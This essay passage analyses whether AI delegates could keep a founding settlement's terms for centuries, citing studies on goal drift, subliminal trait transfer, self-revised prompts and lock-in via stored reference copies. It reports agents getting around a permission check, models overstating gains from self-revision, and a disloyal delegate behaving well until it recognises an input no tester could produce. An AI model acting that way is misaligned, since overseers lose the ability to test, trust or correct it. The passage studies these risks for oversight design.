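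Newer models drift much less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found practically no drift over 30 quarters. Their prompt was more explicit than the original study's, but GPT-4o mini, an older model, still drifted with that prompt, so the wording can't explain all of the improvement.

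Drift may also level off by itself. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that in long conversations, models' departures from the user's original instructions settled at a finite level, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered that level. For example, suppose each exchange adds one point of drift and the model corrects a tenth of the accumulated drift. The total then stops growing at 10 points. If reminders raise the correction to a fifth, it stops at 5. A delegate could easily be reminded by rereading the founders' terms before every ruling.

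But damage can build up even when the amount of drift stays constant. If a delegate wrongly rules against a community at a constant rate, and the community loses 0.5% of its remaining share each year as a result, it will lose half its share in about 140 years.

### When a system rewrites its own instructions

An AI delegate that served for decades would have to learn, and the group might let it revise its own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from four companies rewrite their own system prompts, which started empty. In each round, a model could draft a new prompt, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it or declare that it needed no more changes. Each model completed three runs under each of three conditions: no assigned goal, a goal of becoming happier, and a goal of becoming better by whatever standard it chose. This made 54 runs, normally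 limited to 20 rounds each.

In these runs, repeated self-revision did not lead to runaway change, even when nobody was steering it. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model. These values were already in the first prompts the models wrote, and they persisted even in a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 rewrites. No model in any run developed a value that favoured deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm. A search of the 134 prompts written by the models that could do whatever they liked found no words about domination, deceit or seizing power.

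Part of the explanation is probably that only the prompt changed, while the same trained network wrote every draft. Stroganov's check supports this, since the values in each model's final prompts were closer to those the same model named without any rewriting than to those of other models. A delegate whose network kept changing would not have this source of stability.

The study also measured what was written in the prompts, which can differ from how a model behaves. To see whether the rewrites improved anything, Stroganov generated answers under the old and new prompts and had a model choose between them without knowing which was which. This judge couldn't reliably tell GPT-4o's old and new answers apart in any of 20 comparisons, although GPT-4o had described its changes as major advances. GPT-5.1's older prompt won eight comparisons and its newer one won three, with seven undecided. In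 631 notes about their tests and changes, the models never mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. Rulers who read only a delegate's explanations of its new rules could easily believe that the rules were improving.

In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt lacked at least one of four basic values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty) that an earlier one had contained. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The model may well have stayed helpful without being told to. But many prompts also left out the users it was supposed to serve, who appeared in 99% of prompts when the task was to improve and 31% when it was to become happier.

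This matters for the settlement because the founders made their promise to particular people. A delegate could remain honest, clear and curious even after its instructions stopped mentioning the three communities.

### From one model to the next

The group would eventually replace its delegate with a better one. Menon and colleagues tested a small version of this. They let GPT-4o mini run the simulated fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, then gave its full history to a newer model, which ran the fund for ten more. The newer models had the right goal in their system prompts and had kept to it when they ran the fund from the start. Yet Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the older model's drift and generally drifted further. Models that write out their reasoning before acting did better, though some identified the right goal and still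 didn't pursue it fully.

GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently resisted drift across the fund experiments. In the hardest one, where the older model had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong shares they had inherited. A new delegate that treated its predecessors' rulings as precedent might divide each newly reached star system correctly but leave past injustices uncorrected.

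This weakness would be hard to screen for, because Qwen3-235B was among the best at obeying its system prompt when a user's message contradicted it, but it still picked up the older model's drift. The effect also depended heavily on the setting and looked different when agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room. The researchers ran each fund experiment ten times and each emergency room experiment five times, so the results are only a rough guide to how often a model would inherit another's drift.

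An agent's history might sometimes protect the recipients. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the original goal. Similarly, a delegate with a long record of honouring the settlement might keep honouring it after a later ruler rewrote its instructions, at least until he also erased the record.

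Training can pass a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked this effect over ten generations. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to favour owls. Each copy wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and the researchers discarded any that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining numbers, had it write more numbers, and repeated the process. Only the first model in each line was trained on text about owls.

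When the researchers asked the models to choose an animal, the first generation mentioned owls every time, the next generation 56% of the time, and the tenth generation after the first 21% of the time. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original's toward that of the owl-trained models. The last generation still had about 58% of that shift.

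Without the usual system prompt, the last generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the internal shift was still present on every question. Adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls in about a fifth of its answers, even without the system prompt. A delegate could therefore pass every behavioural test and still have a tendency that appears only in circumstances the tests didn't cover.

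A bias against the recipients could survive ten replacements of the delegate, even if a filter removed every mention of them. The founders' commitment to sharing would lose most of its visible effect after ten replacements if each delegate learned it only from the previous one's unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. But the group would presumably teach each new delegate the terms directly, which should preserve the commitment much better.

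These results come from a narrow set-up. The researchers chose two of the three lines because most of their output passed the filter. When they gave the models more room to change during training, the trait barely reached the next generation, but the filter had also left much less training data. Every generation also started from the same original model, and earlier attempts to pass traits between different models through numbers mostly failed.

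Other work suggests that repeated training rarely makes a trait stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that earlier versions had written, to see whether traits such as a fixation on bliss or a tendency to misbehave would build up. A trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials (about 4%), and in some of those the growth disappeared when the researchers used 50 samples instead of 30. Vo and colleagues add that when a trait did grow, the model's writing got worse, so overseers might have some warning. Still, if a group retrained its delegates in twenty separate series over the centuries, each with that 12-in-270 chance, there would be about a 60% chance that a trait grew in at least one.

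### Faults that pass the test

Faults spread further when the process that selects new versions rewards them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on systems that improve themselves, compares two coding agents that each get around a permission check to finish a job. One keeps no record of the workaround, so the fault ends there. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the work and uses it again. Developers may then train a new model on that work, and deleting the saved skill won't remove what the new model has learned.

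A delegate could unintentionally create a bad precedent this way. Suppose one community doesn't reply to an urgent request for consent, and the delegate treats its silence as agreement. The decision turns out well, so the delegate records the rule but not the emergency that justified it, and later delegates apply the rule to ordinary disputes. Gong and colleagues describe the same kind of loss, in which a system summarises a successful strategy without the conditions that made it safe. They also cite work that links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions. If delegates help to judge their successors, they may approve successors that share their faults.

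According to the review, much of the work it cites shows a fault in one model or after one update, which isn't evidence that faults build up over many updates. Finding the same fault in several later models doesn't prove that they inherited it either, since a common cause may have produced it in all of them.

Testing each new delegate before it takes over is well worth doing, but it may not catch every failure. Suppose that of 100 candidates, 60 would honour the settlement, 30 would visibly break it in the test, and 10 would pass the test but fail the recipients after taking over. The test removes the 30, so the 10 hidden failures make up 14% of the remaining 70 candidates, up from 10% of the original 100.

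Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates the same problem over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a real value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models with higher scores leave more copies. If scores and real values are normally distributed around zero with correlation $\rho$, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

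$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This comes to 25% when the test reveals nothing about real value ($\rho = 0$), about 10% when $\rho$ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. With the uninformative test, selection raised the deceptive share from 25% to about 35%. Selecting more strictly by the same test made almost no difference, but using a test that better tracked real value helped a great deal.

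In another version, a tenth of the beliefs came from a harmful cluster that scored as well as the good beliefs, and about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. These figures may exaggerate the increase, because the 32% counts all harmful beliefs that score well, including any from outside that cluster. Eicher reduced deception significantly without lowering test scores only by combining evaluators that improved over time, tests that adapted to the models, and random changes in the models' beliefs.

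No actual AI system took part in the simulation, so its percentages can't be applied to real delegates. But the founders are still likely to face the underlying problem, because some of the situations that matter most, such as dividing the first new galaxy, will be hard to imitate in a test. Human candidates pose the same difficulty, since they might praise the settlement for twenty years without meaning it.

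### Comparing each version with the original

Slow drift is easy to miss if each new delegate has to match only the one before it. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of its predecessor's faithfulness to the founders' terms. It then always looks 99% as good as the version it replaces. Measured against an original score of 100, however, the score after $n$ generations is

$$100 \times 0.99^{\,n}$$

which is about 90 after ten generations and 37 after 100. If overseers investigate any drop of more than 5%, a comparison with the previous version never gives them a reason to act. A comparison with the original does so at the sixth generation.

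The result over a century depends on how often the group replaces its delegates. Replacing them once a year gives 100 generations, while replacing them every two months gives 600 and the score falls to about 0.2. To keep the score above 50 at that faster pace, each generation would have to lower it by less than about 0.12%.

The loss may not be constant, and changes in random directions would partly cancel out. In the owl experiment, the loss per generation shrank over time. Vo and colleagues fitted a curve to the internal shift, which falls by only about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. Extended to 100 generations, far beyond the ten they observed, the curve would still leave 45%.

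Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a monitoring system that compares a model with its starting point, so that small changes in each cycle can't add up unnoticed. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, improve its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and factual tasks over up to 20 cycles. Their drift index combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall distribution of answers. It averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 for the three kinds of task, below the alarm level of 0.44 set using 18 trial tasks. Most of the increase in drift came in the first few cycles. Quality rose by 18% in coding and 17% in mathematics but only 4% on the factual tasks. The factual tasks also produced all 170 violations of the researchers' rules, more than half of which were fabrications.

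The paper's figures should be read with some caution, because it reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks reached a stable result and in another that 91.5% did. Its index also measures changes in text, which may be a poor guide to changes in judgement. The rulings "the community may keep its temples" and "the community may not keep its temples" differ by one word, so the index could easily rate them as similar. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a system with its starting point won't reveal a problem that was there from the start.

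Distance from the original also doesn't show whether a change is drift or a revision the founders would have accepted, such as a ban on a kind of digital mind that turned out to be suffering. A large distance is a reason to investigate, but someone still has to make that judgment.

Even with a perfect measure, justifying confidence over centuries would take far more trials than anyone has run. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). Stroganov's 54 runs without a harmful value are compatible with a rate of about 5%. To show that the risk is below 0.1% per generation, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even at 0.1%, the chance of getting through 600 generations without a failure would be only 55%. The trials would also have to resemble the delegate's real work, and managing a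 toy fund for 30 quarters has little in common with interpreting a promise to a religious community for 300 years.

### Behaviour that carries over by default

AI systems might also change too little. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models could carry over into far more capable ones, even though the companies describe their current rules as provisional. New models learn partly from old models' output and from what people write about those older models. Companies are reluctant to reopen rules that many departments have agreed on and billions of conversations have tested. Customers build products that depend on how a model behaves, and a public used to impartial answers may object if a model stops giving them.

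This would help the recipients if the first delegates treated their shares as settled, but it could hurt them if those delegates were flawed or followed rules too crude for what came later. Forethought imagines a few months of extremely rapid progress in which overworked supervisors reuse the previous model's written rules for each new model because they have no time to write better ones. Rules written for a delegate that settled disputes between neighbours might then govern one that allocates galaxies.

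Some of these pressures would be weaker under a controlling group. Customers can change supplier, and citizens can protest or vote, but the recipients could do little to stop the group from changing its delegates. Forethought also doubts that inertia protects specific, easily noticed behaviour, because a developer can train a model on examples of the opposite. Broad attitudes may be harder to change quickly. The founders might therefore do better to train their delegates to respect other people's ways of life in general, as well as to follow the 10% rule, so that a later ruler would have more training to undo.

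The founders should also take special care over first decisions. Forethought calls the period before habits form around a new ability a "wet cement" moment, and a delegate's first ruling on a new kind of mind or a newly reached region could set the pattern for all later ones. Forethought recommends preparing alternative rules and training data in advance, so that developers can correct a model quickly when they discover a mistake. This is risky for the founders, because a later ruler who wanted the recipients' 30% could use the same tools to retrain the delegates in weeks.

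## Using AI to hold the group to its original terms

A ruler who can retrain the AI delegates in weeks can end the settlement just as quickly. But the founders could also try to use AI to keep their terms in force after they are gone. The most detailed proposal for this is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Their examples of goals that an institution could preserve include making decisions democratically, banning weapons of mass destruction and revering a particular religion. The founders could use the same method to preserve a promise to give three communities 10% each.

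### Storing what the founders meant

Writing preserves people's words but very little of what they would have said about a new case. The Bible still influences the world, but nobody can find out what the people who wrote it would have thought about dilemmas modern technology has created, because they didn't record enough of their views. A written settlement would have the same problem, perhaps within a generation or two.

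The three researchers therefore suggest storing minds as well as texts. One option is whole-brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer. Another is an AI system built to predict how the founders would view a case they had never considered. It would spend a long time asking them how the terms should apply to unusual cases, and would keep a large record of what they said and did. The version stored at the end of this process is the reference copy.

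The researchers think a purpose-built system would give more control over what it pursues than an emulated founder would. Each copy of a founder would care about its own happiness, so copies might come into conflict, and human values change for reasons unrelated to the task. An emulated founder would also be a member of the controlling group and might side with it against the recipients.

The stored data then needs protection, because computer memory occasionally flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back. In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary memory of about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ per bit per day. At that rate, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of getting through a billion years without an error. But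 suppose the computer stores each bit five times and once a day resets all five to whatever the majority shows. An error then survives only if three of the five flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

$$\binom{5}{3}\,(1.5 \times 10^{-11})^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-32}$$

With that protection, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years. Storing each bit only three times would still leave a million or more errors.

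Protecting against larger accidents, such as earthquakes, requires copies in different places. Finnveden imagined five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any day and each able to replace it within a day. The chance that at least one copy always exists over a billion years is then 99.96%. Over five centuries, the chance of losing all five copies on the same day is less than one in five billion. The two precautions together multiply the storage needed by 25, which would be a lot for all of a civilisation's data but little for a few minds.

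These figures assume that accidents at each site are independent, but a ruler who controls all five sites could erase every copy. The founders should therefore also give copies to each community and publish a digital fingerprint of the original. This is a short number, computed from the file, that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The communities could then prove that their copies match the original, though they still couldn't make the group listen to it.

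### Restarting the original for hard cases

Error correction keeps the reference copy unchanged, but the delegates that do the daily work have to learn about the world, and learning may change what they pursue. In new or high-stakes cases, the institution would restart the reference copy from its original state and tell it only what it needs to know. The institution would restart several copies and brief them differently to reduce the influence of any one briefing. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others. The copies would then compare verdicts and discuss any differences.

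Delegates with short tasks could return to a well-tested state after each job. Resetting a delegate that has overseen trade between two communities for decades would erase the knowledge that makes it useful. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have less experienced AI systems supervise such a delegate and test it repeatedly, including in simulated crises. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block any that looked disastrous.

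Some situations are hard to simulate. Decades of experience would take a lot of resources to reproduce, and some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible to create, such as the factors of certain enormous numbers. A disloyal delegate could behave well until it saw such an input, knowing that no tester could have produced it. The researchers suggest supervising the delegate closely whenever such an input appears, and using tools that read its internal workings. It would be a warning sign if the delegate was trying to work out whether it was in a test.

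Nobody knows whether those tools will be good enough, because more capable systems may be harder to read. The researchers think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay a great deal could eventually build highly readable AGI. They roughly estimate, using invented numbers, that a human-level system could examine every part of its own network at a cost within a factor of about a hundred of its training cost.

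The institution would also have to decide who interprets the terms. Every supervisor could learn them for itself, or one central body could interpret them while the supervisors check that everyone else intends to follow its interpretation. The researchers lean towards a central body when the goal is complex, because systems with their own versions of the goal might diverge and end up in conflict. But a delegate a thousand light-years away would wait two thousand years for an answer, so distant regions would need their own reference copies. A single interpreter is also a single point of failure, and would be the easiest kind for the recipients to capture. The researchers suggest having several interpreters that settle their differences before a ruling takes effect.

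### An AGI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill gives a shorter version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. A world-dominating power that wanted to make a constitution permanent would build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police AI could obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building forces not loyal to it. The power would keep copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up its trained network) in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

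This arrangement is much stronger than a set of stored AI advisers because it includes control of the armed forces. If a ruler tried to take the religious community's share, a restarted reference copy could tell him that this would break the terms, but forces that obey the constitution could stop him.

None of this would work unless people could make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended. Dung (2024) argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that if attempts to align AI fail, misaligned AI systems will probably rule the world, in which case there would be no settlement to enforce. But they point out that aligned human-level systems would be enough for their proposal, and that these could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban unsafe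 competitors.

They are confident in their claims about preserving information and defending a dominant institution. They are less certain about keeping AI systems faithful, but still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether.

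These are all estimates of what an institution could achieve if it tried hard. In the discussion of Forethought's paper, Finnveden added that this kind of stability will probably become feasible only after the world has become extremely strange, and that competition among several powers could prevent it. MacAskill thinks a dominant power is reasonably likely to arise in the decades after AGI, but he isn't confident that institutions of this kind will appear.

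### A dispute in year 300

Suppose the settlement promises each "community" its 10%, and for three centuries nobody disputes what the word means. By then the religious community has shrunk to 40,000 people. They ask to pass their share to ten billion digital copies of twelve of their members, who would devote themselves to worship. The government replies that twelve people copied many times are not a community, that the real community is dying out, and that its share should revert to the controlling group.

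The reference copy knows what the founders had in mind, a body of people who raise children in a faith, argue about it and sometimes leave. Before it can judge this case, it has to learn several things:

- how copying works, and whether the copies become different people over time
- whether the twelve members agreed to it, and whether a copy can stop worshipping or leave
- who would control the machines that the copies run on
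- how earlier delegates ruled on similar cases, such as a single member who replaced a dying body with a digital one
- how people now use the word "community", so that it doesn't misread the documents.

The reference copy may need to be told about three centuries of politics to judge fairly. If the community shrank because the government made it hard to recruit new members, for example, a copy without that information might accept that the community had died out naturally. But each extra fact is another opportunity to influence the verdict, so choosing which facts to include is part of the dispute.

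Suppose the fully briefed reference copy rules that the digital worshippers may inherit the share. The copy may have sensibly applied the founders' terms to new facts, or the briefing may have changed its values. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons to suspect value drift, each with its own test.

The clearest case is a contradiction that any sensible listener would recognise. If the founders said that a community's share must never support members who can't leave, and the digital worshippers can't leave, then the ruling breaks the terms. More information about how copying works would not remove the contradiction.

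A ruling is also suspect if a less-informed copy hears a short, faithful summary of it and is confident that it breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken. The researchers suggest giving limited AI systems the job of searching for such summaries. But a summary can make almost any good decision sound terrible by leaving something out. For example, the same ruling could be summarized as "ten billion copies of a dozen people now own a tenth of everything", which sounds absurd, or as "the faithful left their property to their successors", which sounds harmless. The institution would need either to define a faithful summary strictly or to tell the less-informed copy to object only if it is sure that no missing detail could justify the ruling.

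The remaining test checks whether verdicts depend on something the copies themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments. Suppose 45 of 50 copies approve after hearing the community's case first, but only 15 of another 50 approve after hearing the government's case first. Both groups had the same facts, so the order must have swayed many of them. If the results were 42 and 41, order would be much less likely to explain the verdicts.

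If the ruling passes all three tests, the founders would probably have accepted it. If it fails and the copies can't resolve their disagreement, the researchers advise choosing an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best. Here, the living members could keep the share and create a few digital members who were free to leave. The share should not revert to the group by default, because that would give the group a reason to make disputes impossible to resolve.

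### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

Comparing many copies works very well against random mistakes. If 101 copies each have an independent 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, at least 51 must err for the majority to be wrong. The probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{101-k} \approx 10^{-24}$$

But the copies are nearly identical, so they may all have the same fault. The table compares purely independent errors with a case that adds a 1% chance of a fault that makes every copy wrong.

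| Number of copies | Wrong majority, independent errors only | Wrong majority, with a 1% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 101 | about $10^{-22}$% | 1.00% |

If there is a 1% chance that all copies of the AI share a fault, going from 11 copies to 101 barely reduces the risk of a wrong ruling, and no number of copies can bring it below 1%. If each of 50 major disputes carried its own 1% chance of a shared fault, the chance of at least one wrong ruling would be about 39%.

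Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, described such a fault in the discussion of Forethought's paper. He imagined a civilisation permanently committed to producing pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that is common among the civilisation's AI systems, and the design produces something else.

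The same could happen to the pleasure-seeking community in the settlement. Its members might ask the reference copies whether a new kind of mind is really in bliss. If all 101 wrongly said yes, the community could fill its star systems with minds that feel nothing. The three tests for drift might not reveal the mistake, because a less-informed copy would have the same flaw and find the summary convincing, and changing the order of the arguments would make no difference.

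Finnveden broadly agreed with Dai. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many different people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that a competent civilisation trying to get the answer right would probably succeed, though he was more pessimistic about one strongly attached to its existing views.

Building reference copies to different designs would help too. If two designs each have a 1% chance of a serious fault and the faults are independent, the chance that both are faulty is 0.01%. The founders could require both designs to agree before anyone reduces a share. But two designs trained on the same texts or built by the same engineers might well have the same faults. If half of each design's risk came from a common cause, the chance that both were faulty would be about 0.5%, which is half the risk with one design.

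### Learning, changing concepts and biased briefings

Some accounts of AI stability assume that a system could keep its values in a separate part that learning never changes. Hanson calls this "value modularity" in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* and sees many good reasons to doubt it. The proposal by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doesn't depend on it. They accept that AGI might store its values as humans seem to, in a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. Most of the resetting and testing they propose would be unnecessary if an AI's values sat in a separate file, because protecting the file would be enough. Their proposal answers Hanson's objection fairly well for a reference copy that wakes up, judges one case and stops. It is less convincing for a delegate that needs decades of experience, and current models sometimes pick up drift from another model's history.

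Restarting the original AI also doesn't help if the concepts in the terms no longer fit the world. An "ontological crisis" is a change in an agent's picture of the world that leaves its goal without a clear meaning. For example, if people in year 300 can merge and split their minds at will, there might be no clear answer to how many members a community has.

A stored mind handles this better than a text because it knows why the founders used a word. If they wanted to protect communities so that people could live by their own beliefs, it can check who now lives by those beliefs. Sometimes the founders' purpose won't settle the matter, and there may be no fact about what they would have said. A central interpreter could still pick one reading for everyone, which might prevent a conflict. But that would be a new decision, and the institution should say so instead of presenting it as the founders'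 own.

Whoever briefs the reference copies can also influence them. Giving the copies different briefings provides little protection if all the briefings draw on an archive that the group controls. The government could deliberately mislead all 101 copies in the same way by deleting the records of how it stopped the religious community from recruiting.

The founders could give each community the right to keep its own archive and brief some of the AI copies, and let the copies question both sides. The group might still forge records, but it would have to make them consistent with three archives it didn't control. This safeguard would fail if the group gained control of those archives.

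### What it would cost to prevent all drift

An institution could shield its AI systems from any arguments that reliably changed their values. It could also stop research in philosophy, or even technological progress, to prevent new dilemmas. The three researchers note that a value system could survive this way even if careful thought would have shown it to be incoherent. They describe these measures to show what is possible, and Finnveden said that keeping all AI systems away from ethics "seems like a bad idea".

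Dai doubted that any filter could block every argument that exploits a flaw in reasoning. He also pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so it may be hard to stop philosophical progress without also stopping technology. He thought the value lost to permanence mattered more than whether permanence was feasible. If the only workable method gave up 99% of the universe's potential value, few founders should want to use it.

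The founders could avoid much of this drawback by preserving only the terms that protect the recipients, for example in a short unamendable clause, and leaving everything else open to debate. A ban on moral inquiry would also break the founders' promise, since a religious community that can't study theology isn't free to use its share as it sees fit. But applying even these narrow terms sometimes requires moral judgement, as in the dispute over digital worshippers, so the reference copies would need to be able to think about ethics.

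Starting 101 reference copies to settle a dispute and then shutting them down could also be a serious wrong if the copies can suffer or have an interest in continuing to exist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that some of their methods would have severe ethical problems if anyone applied them to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. But they say that what harms an AI might be very different from what harms a person, and that designers may be able to create minds for which restarting is harmless. They add that the methods are worth studying either way, because unscrupulous people might use them.

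That last point justifies the research but not the founders' use of the method. The founders could at least ask the AI system before storing it, and pause copies instead of deleting them. Copies that expect to be shut down after the verdict would also have a personal interest in whether copied minds have rights, so they may not judge the digital worshippers' claim neutrally.

### Sceptics about unchanging institutions

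Hanson's doubts about long-lived institutions and software apply to this proposal too. Another sceptic, in an online discussion of Dung's paper, thought AGI could make some kinds of lock-in more likely but doubted that any group would keep the same form and power over very long periods. Civilisation has never had much central control over its culture, so cultural and evolutionary pressures might change people's values even if every AI system followed its instructions.

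Firms and nations change partly because their founders leave and new people interpret the old purposes. The proposal partly addresses this, because a reference copy would let the group consult its founders' judgement whenever it wanted, which no past institution could do. But the copy would stay the same while the world around it changed, which is often why software stops working well. It would need more explained to it after 300 years than after 30, and much more after 3,000, so the people who brief it would gain influence over time.

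The sceptics' argument is stronger when applied to the people who consult the reference copy. A government could preserve the founders' AI perfectly but gradually stop consulting it, or consult it only on minor matters. For the recipients, that would be little better than losing the copy.

### Who can replace the enforcer

The founders would have good reason to keep a way to override the AI that enforces their terms, because they couldn't be certain it had no hidden fault, and a faulty AI that commanded every army could do far more harm than a broken promise. But their successors would inherit the override. If each handover carries the 10% risk assumed earlier, a settlement whose enforcer can be retrained by any leader has a 7% chance of lasting five centuries, the same as with no enforcer.

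Suppose nobody can override the enforcer, and there is a 5% chance it has a serious hidden fault. If nothing else can end the settlement, it has a 95% chance of lasting. But a fault could be a permanent disaster for the group as well as the recipients. The founders might reduce that risk by keeping an override for the first 20 years. If they found and corrected half the possible faults in that time, the risk would fall to 2.5%.

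This depends on the override actually ending. Whoever holds it could order an extension in year 19. The expiry would bind that person only if the armed forces were already designed to refuse such an order, and if the engineers who maintain those forces couldn't change the design.

The founders could instead require the leader and at least two of the three communities to agree before anyone changes the enforcer. They could then correct a fault that everybody recognised. A hostile leader might still threaten two communities, or bribe them with part of the third's share. Requiring all three to consent would be safer, but it would let a single community block an urgent repair. The founders could let the leader pause the enforcer briefly without anyone's consent, provided that other forces protected the shares during the pause.

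Controlling existing forces is also not enough if a ruler or a rival faction can secretly build an AI army. In MacAskill's version, the constitution's forces would watch for this, so the group would have to accept inspections of its factories.

Reference copies without any forces could still help a little, because a ruler who took the religious community's share would have to defy the copies' verdict in public. But this would protect the community only as far as his colleagues were willing to resist him, and loyal AI soldiers could make their resistance irrelevant.

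An enforcer that could stop the group would end the group's supreme power, at least over the recipients' shares. Few rulers who had just won control of the world would agree to that. They might agree more easily before winning, while each side still feared losing. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Forethought suggests that groups with very different values could design AI systems together to embody a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a similar arrangement for treaties, in which each country would have to verify that the agreement bound all of the other's military and police AI systems.

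Rivals who built such a system together before either had won would solve the commitment problem, because the winner could not cancel the bargain. Founders who have already won can still build one, but only by voluntarily giving up the power to take back the 30%. Even perfectly preserved terms protect the recipients only if those in command cannot replace the enforcer. Otherwise, the founders' successors could store the founders' minds on a thousand worlds, consult them about every dispute and still take everything the communities own.

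## Combining the risks in a worked estimate

Handovers, factions, changed beliefs and drifting AI delegates would all threaten the settlement over the same centuries, so it has to survive all four. The example below combines them. Every input is an assumption, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it:

- The group changes leaders every 20 years, and each new leader keeps the settlement with probability 0.9.
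- Competition between factions ends the settlement with a hazard of 0.2% a year.
- Changed beliefs among people already in power add 0.1% a year.
- Drift in the AI delegates adds 0.05% a year.

The AI figure may well be optimistic. If the group replaced its delegates once a year, researchers would need about 6,000 trials without a failure to show that the risk was that low.

If the four risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each. At any handover date $t$, in years, that is

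$$S(t) = 0.9^{\,t/20} \times e^{-0.0035\,t}$$

That gives 0.59 × 0.70, or about 42%, for one century and 0.072 × 0.174, or about 1%, for five. If the founders find a better way to choose leaders and each leader keeps the settlement with probability 0.99, the chances rise to about 67% and 14%. The starting estimate from the historical record was 38% for one century and 8% for five.

### Which input matters most

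The table shows the settlement's chance of surviving if the founders could remove one risk completely and leave the others as they are.

| Risk removed | 100 years (handovers at 0.9) | 500 years (handovers at 0.9) | 100 years (handovers at 0.99) | 500 years (handovers at 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 1.2% | 67% | 14% |
| Handovers | 70% | 17% | 70% | 17% |
| Factions | 51% | 3.4% | 82% | 37% |
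| Changed beliefs | 46% | 2.1% | 74% | 22% |
| AI delegates | 44% | 1.6% | 70% | 17% |

Factions are the largest risk until the first handover, in year 20. After that, handovers are the largest risk at both horizons if each leader has a 0.9 probability of keeping the settlement, but factions are the largest if that probability is 0.99. The two risks are equal at about 0.96, so founders who achieve a higher probability should probably focus less on choosing leaders and more on keeping the factions in balance.

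The ranking also depends on whether a risk builds up with time or with events. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, separates "state hazard", which grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, from "step hazard", which comes with each advance however quickly it happens. The example treats AI drift as a yearly risk, but the risk may instead come with each replacement of a delegate. If the 0.05% applies to each new delegate and the group replaces its delegates every two months, the yearly hazard is 0.3%, which is higher than the hazard from factions. The settlement's chances then fall from 42% to 32% over a century and from 1.2% to 0.4% over five centuries.

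### One cause behind several failures

These risks are probably not independent. Within a few months, a new leader may bring in his own faction and a doctrine that justifies what it wants, and then give the AI delegates new instructions.

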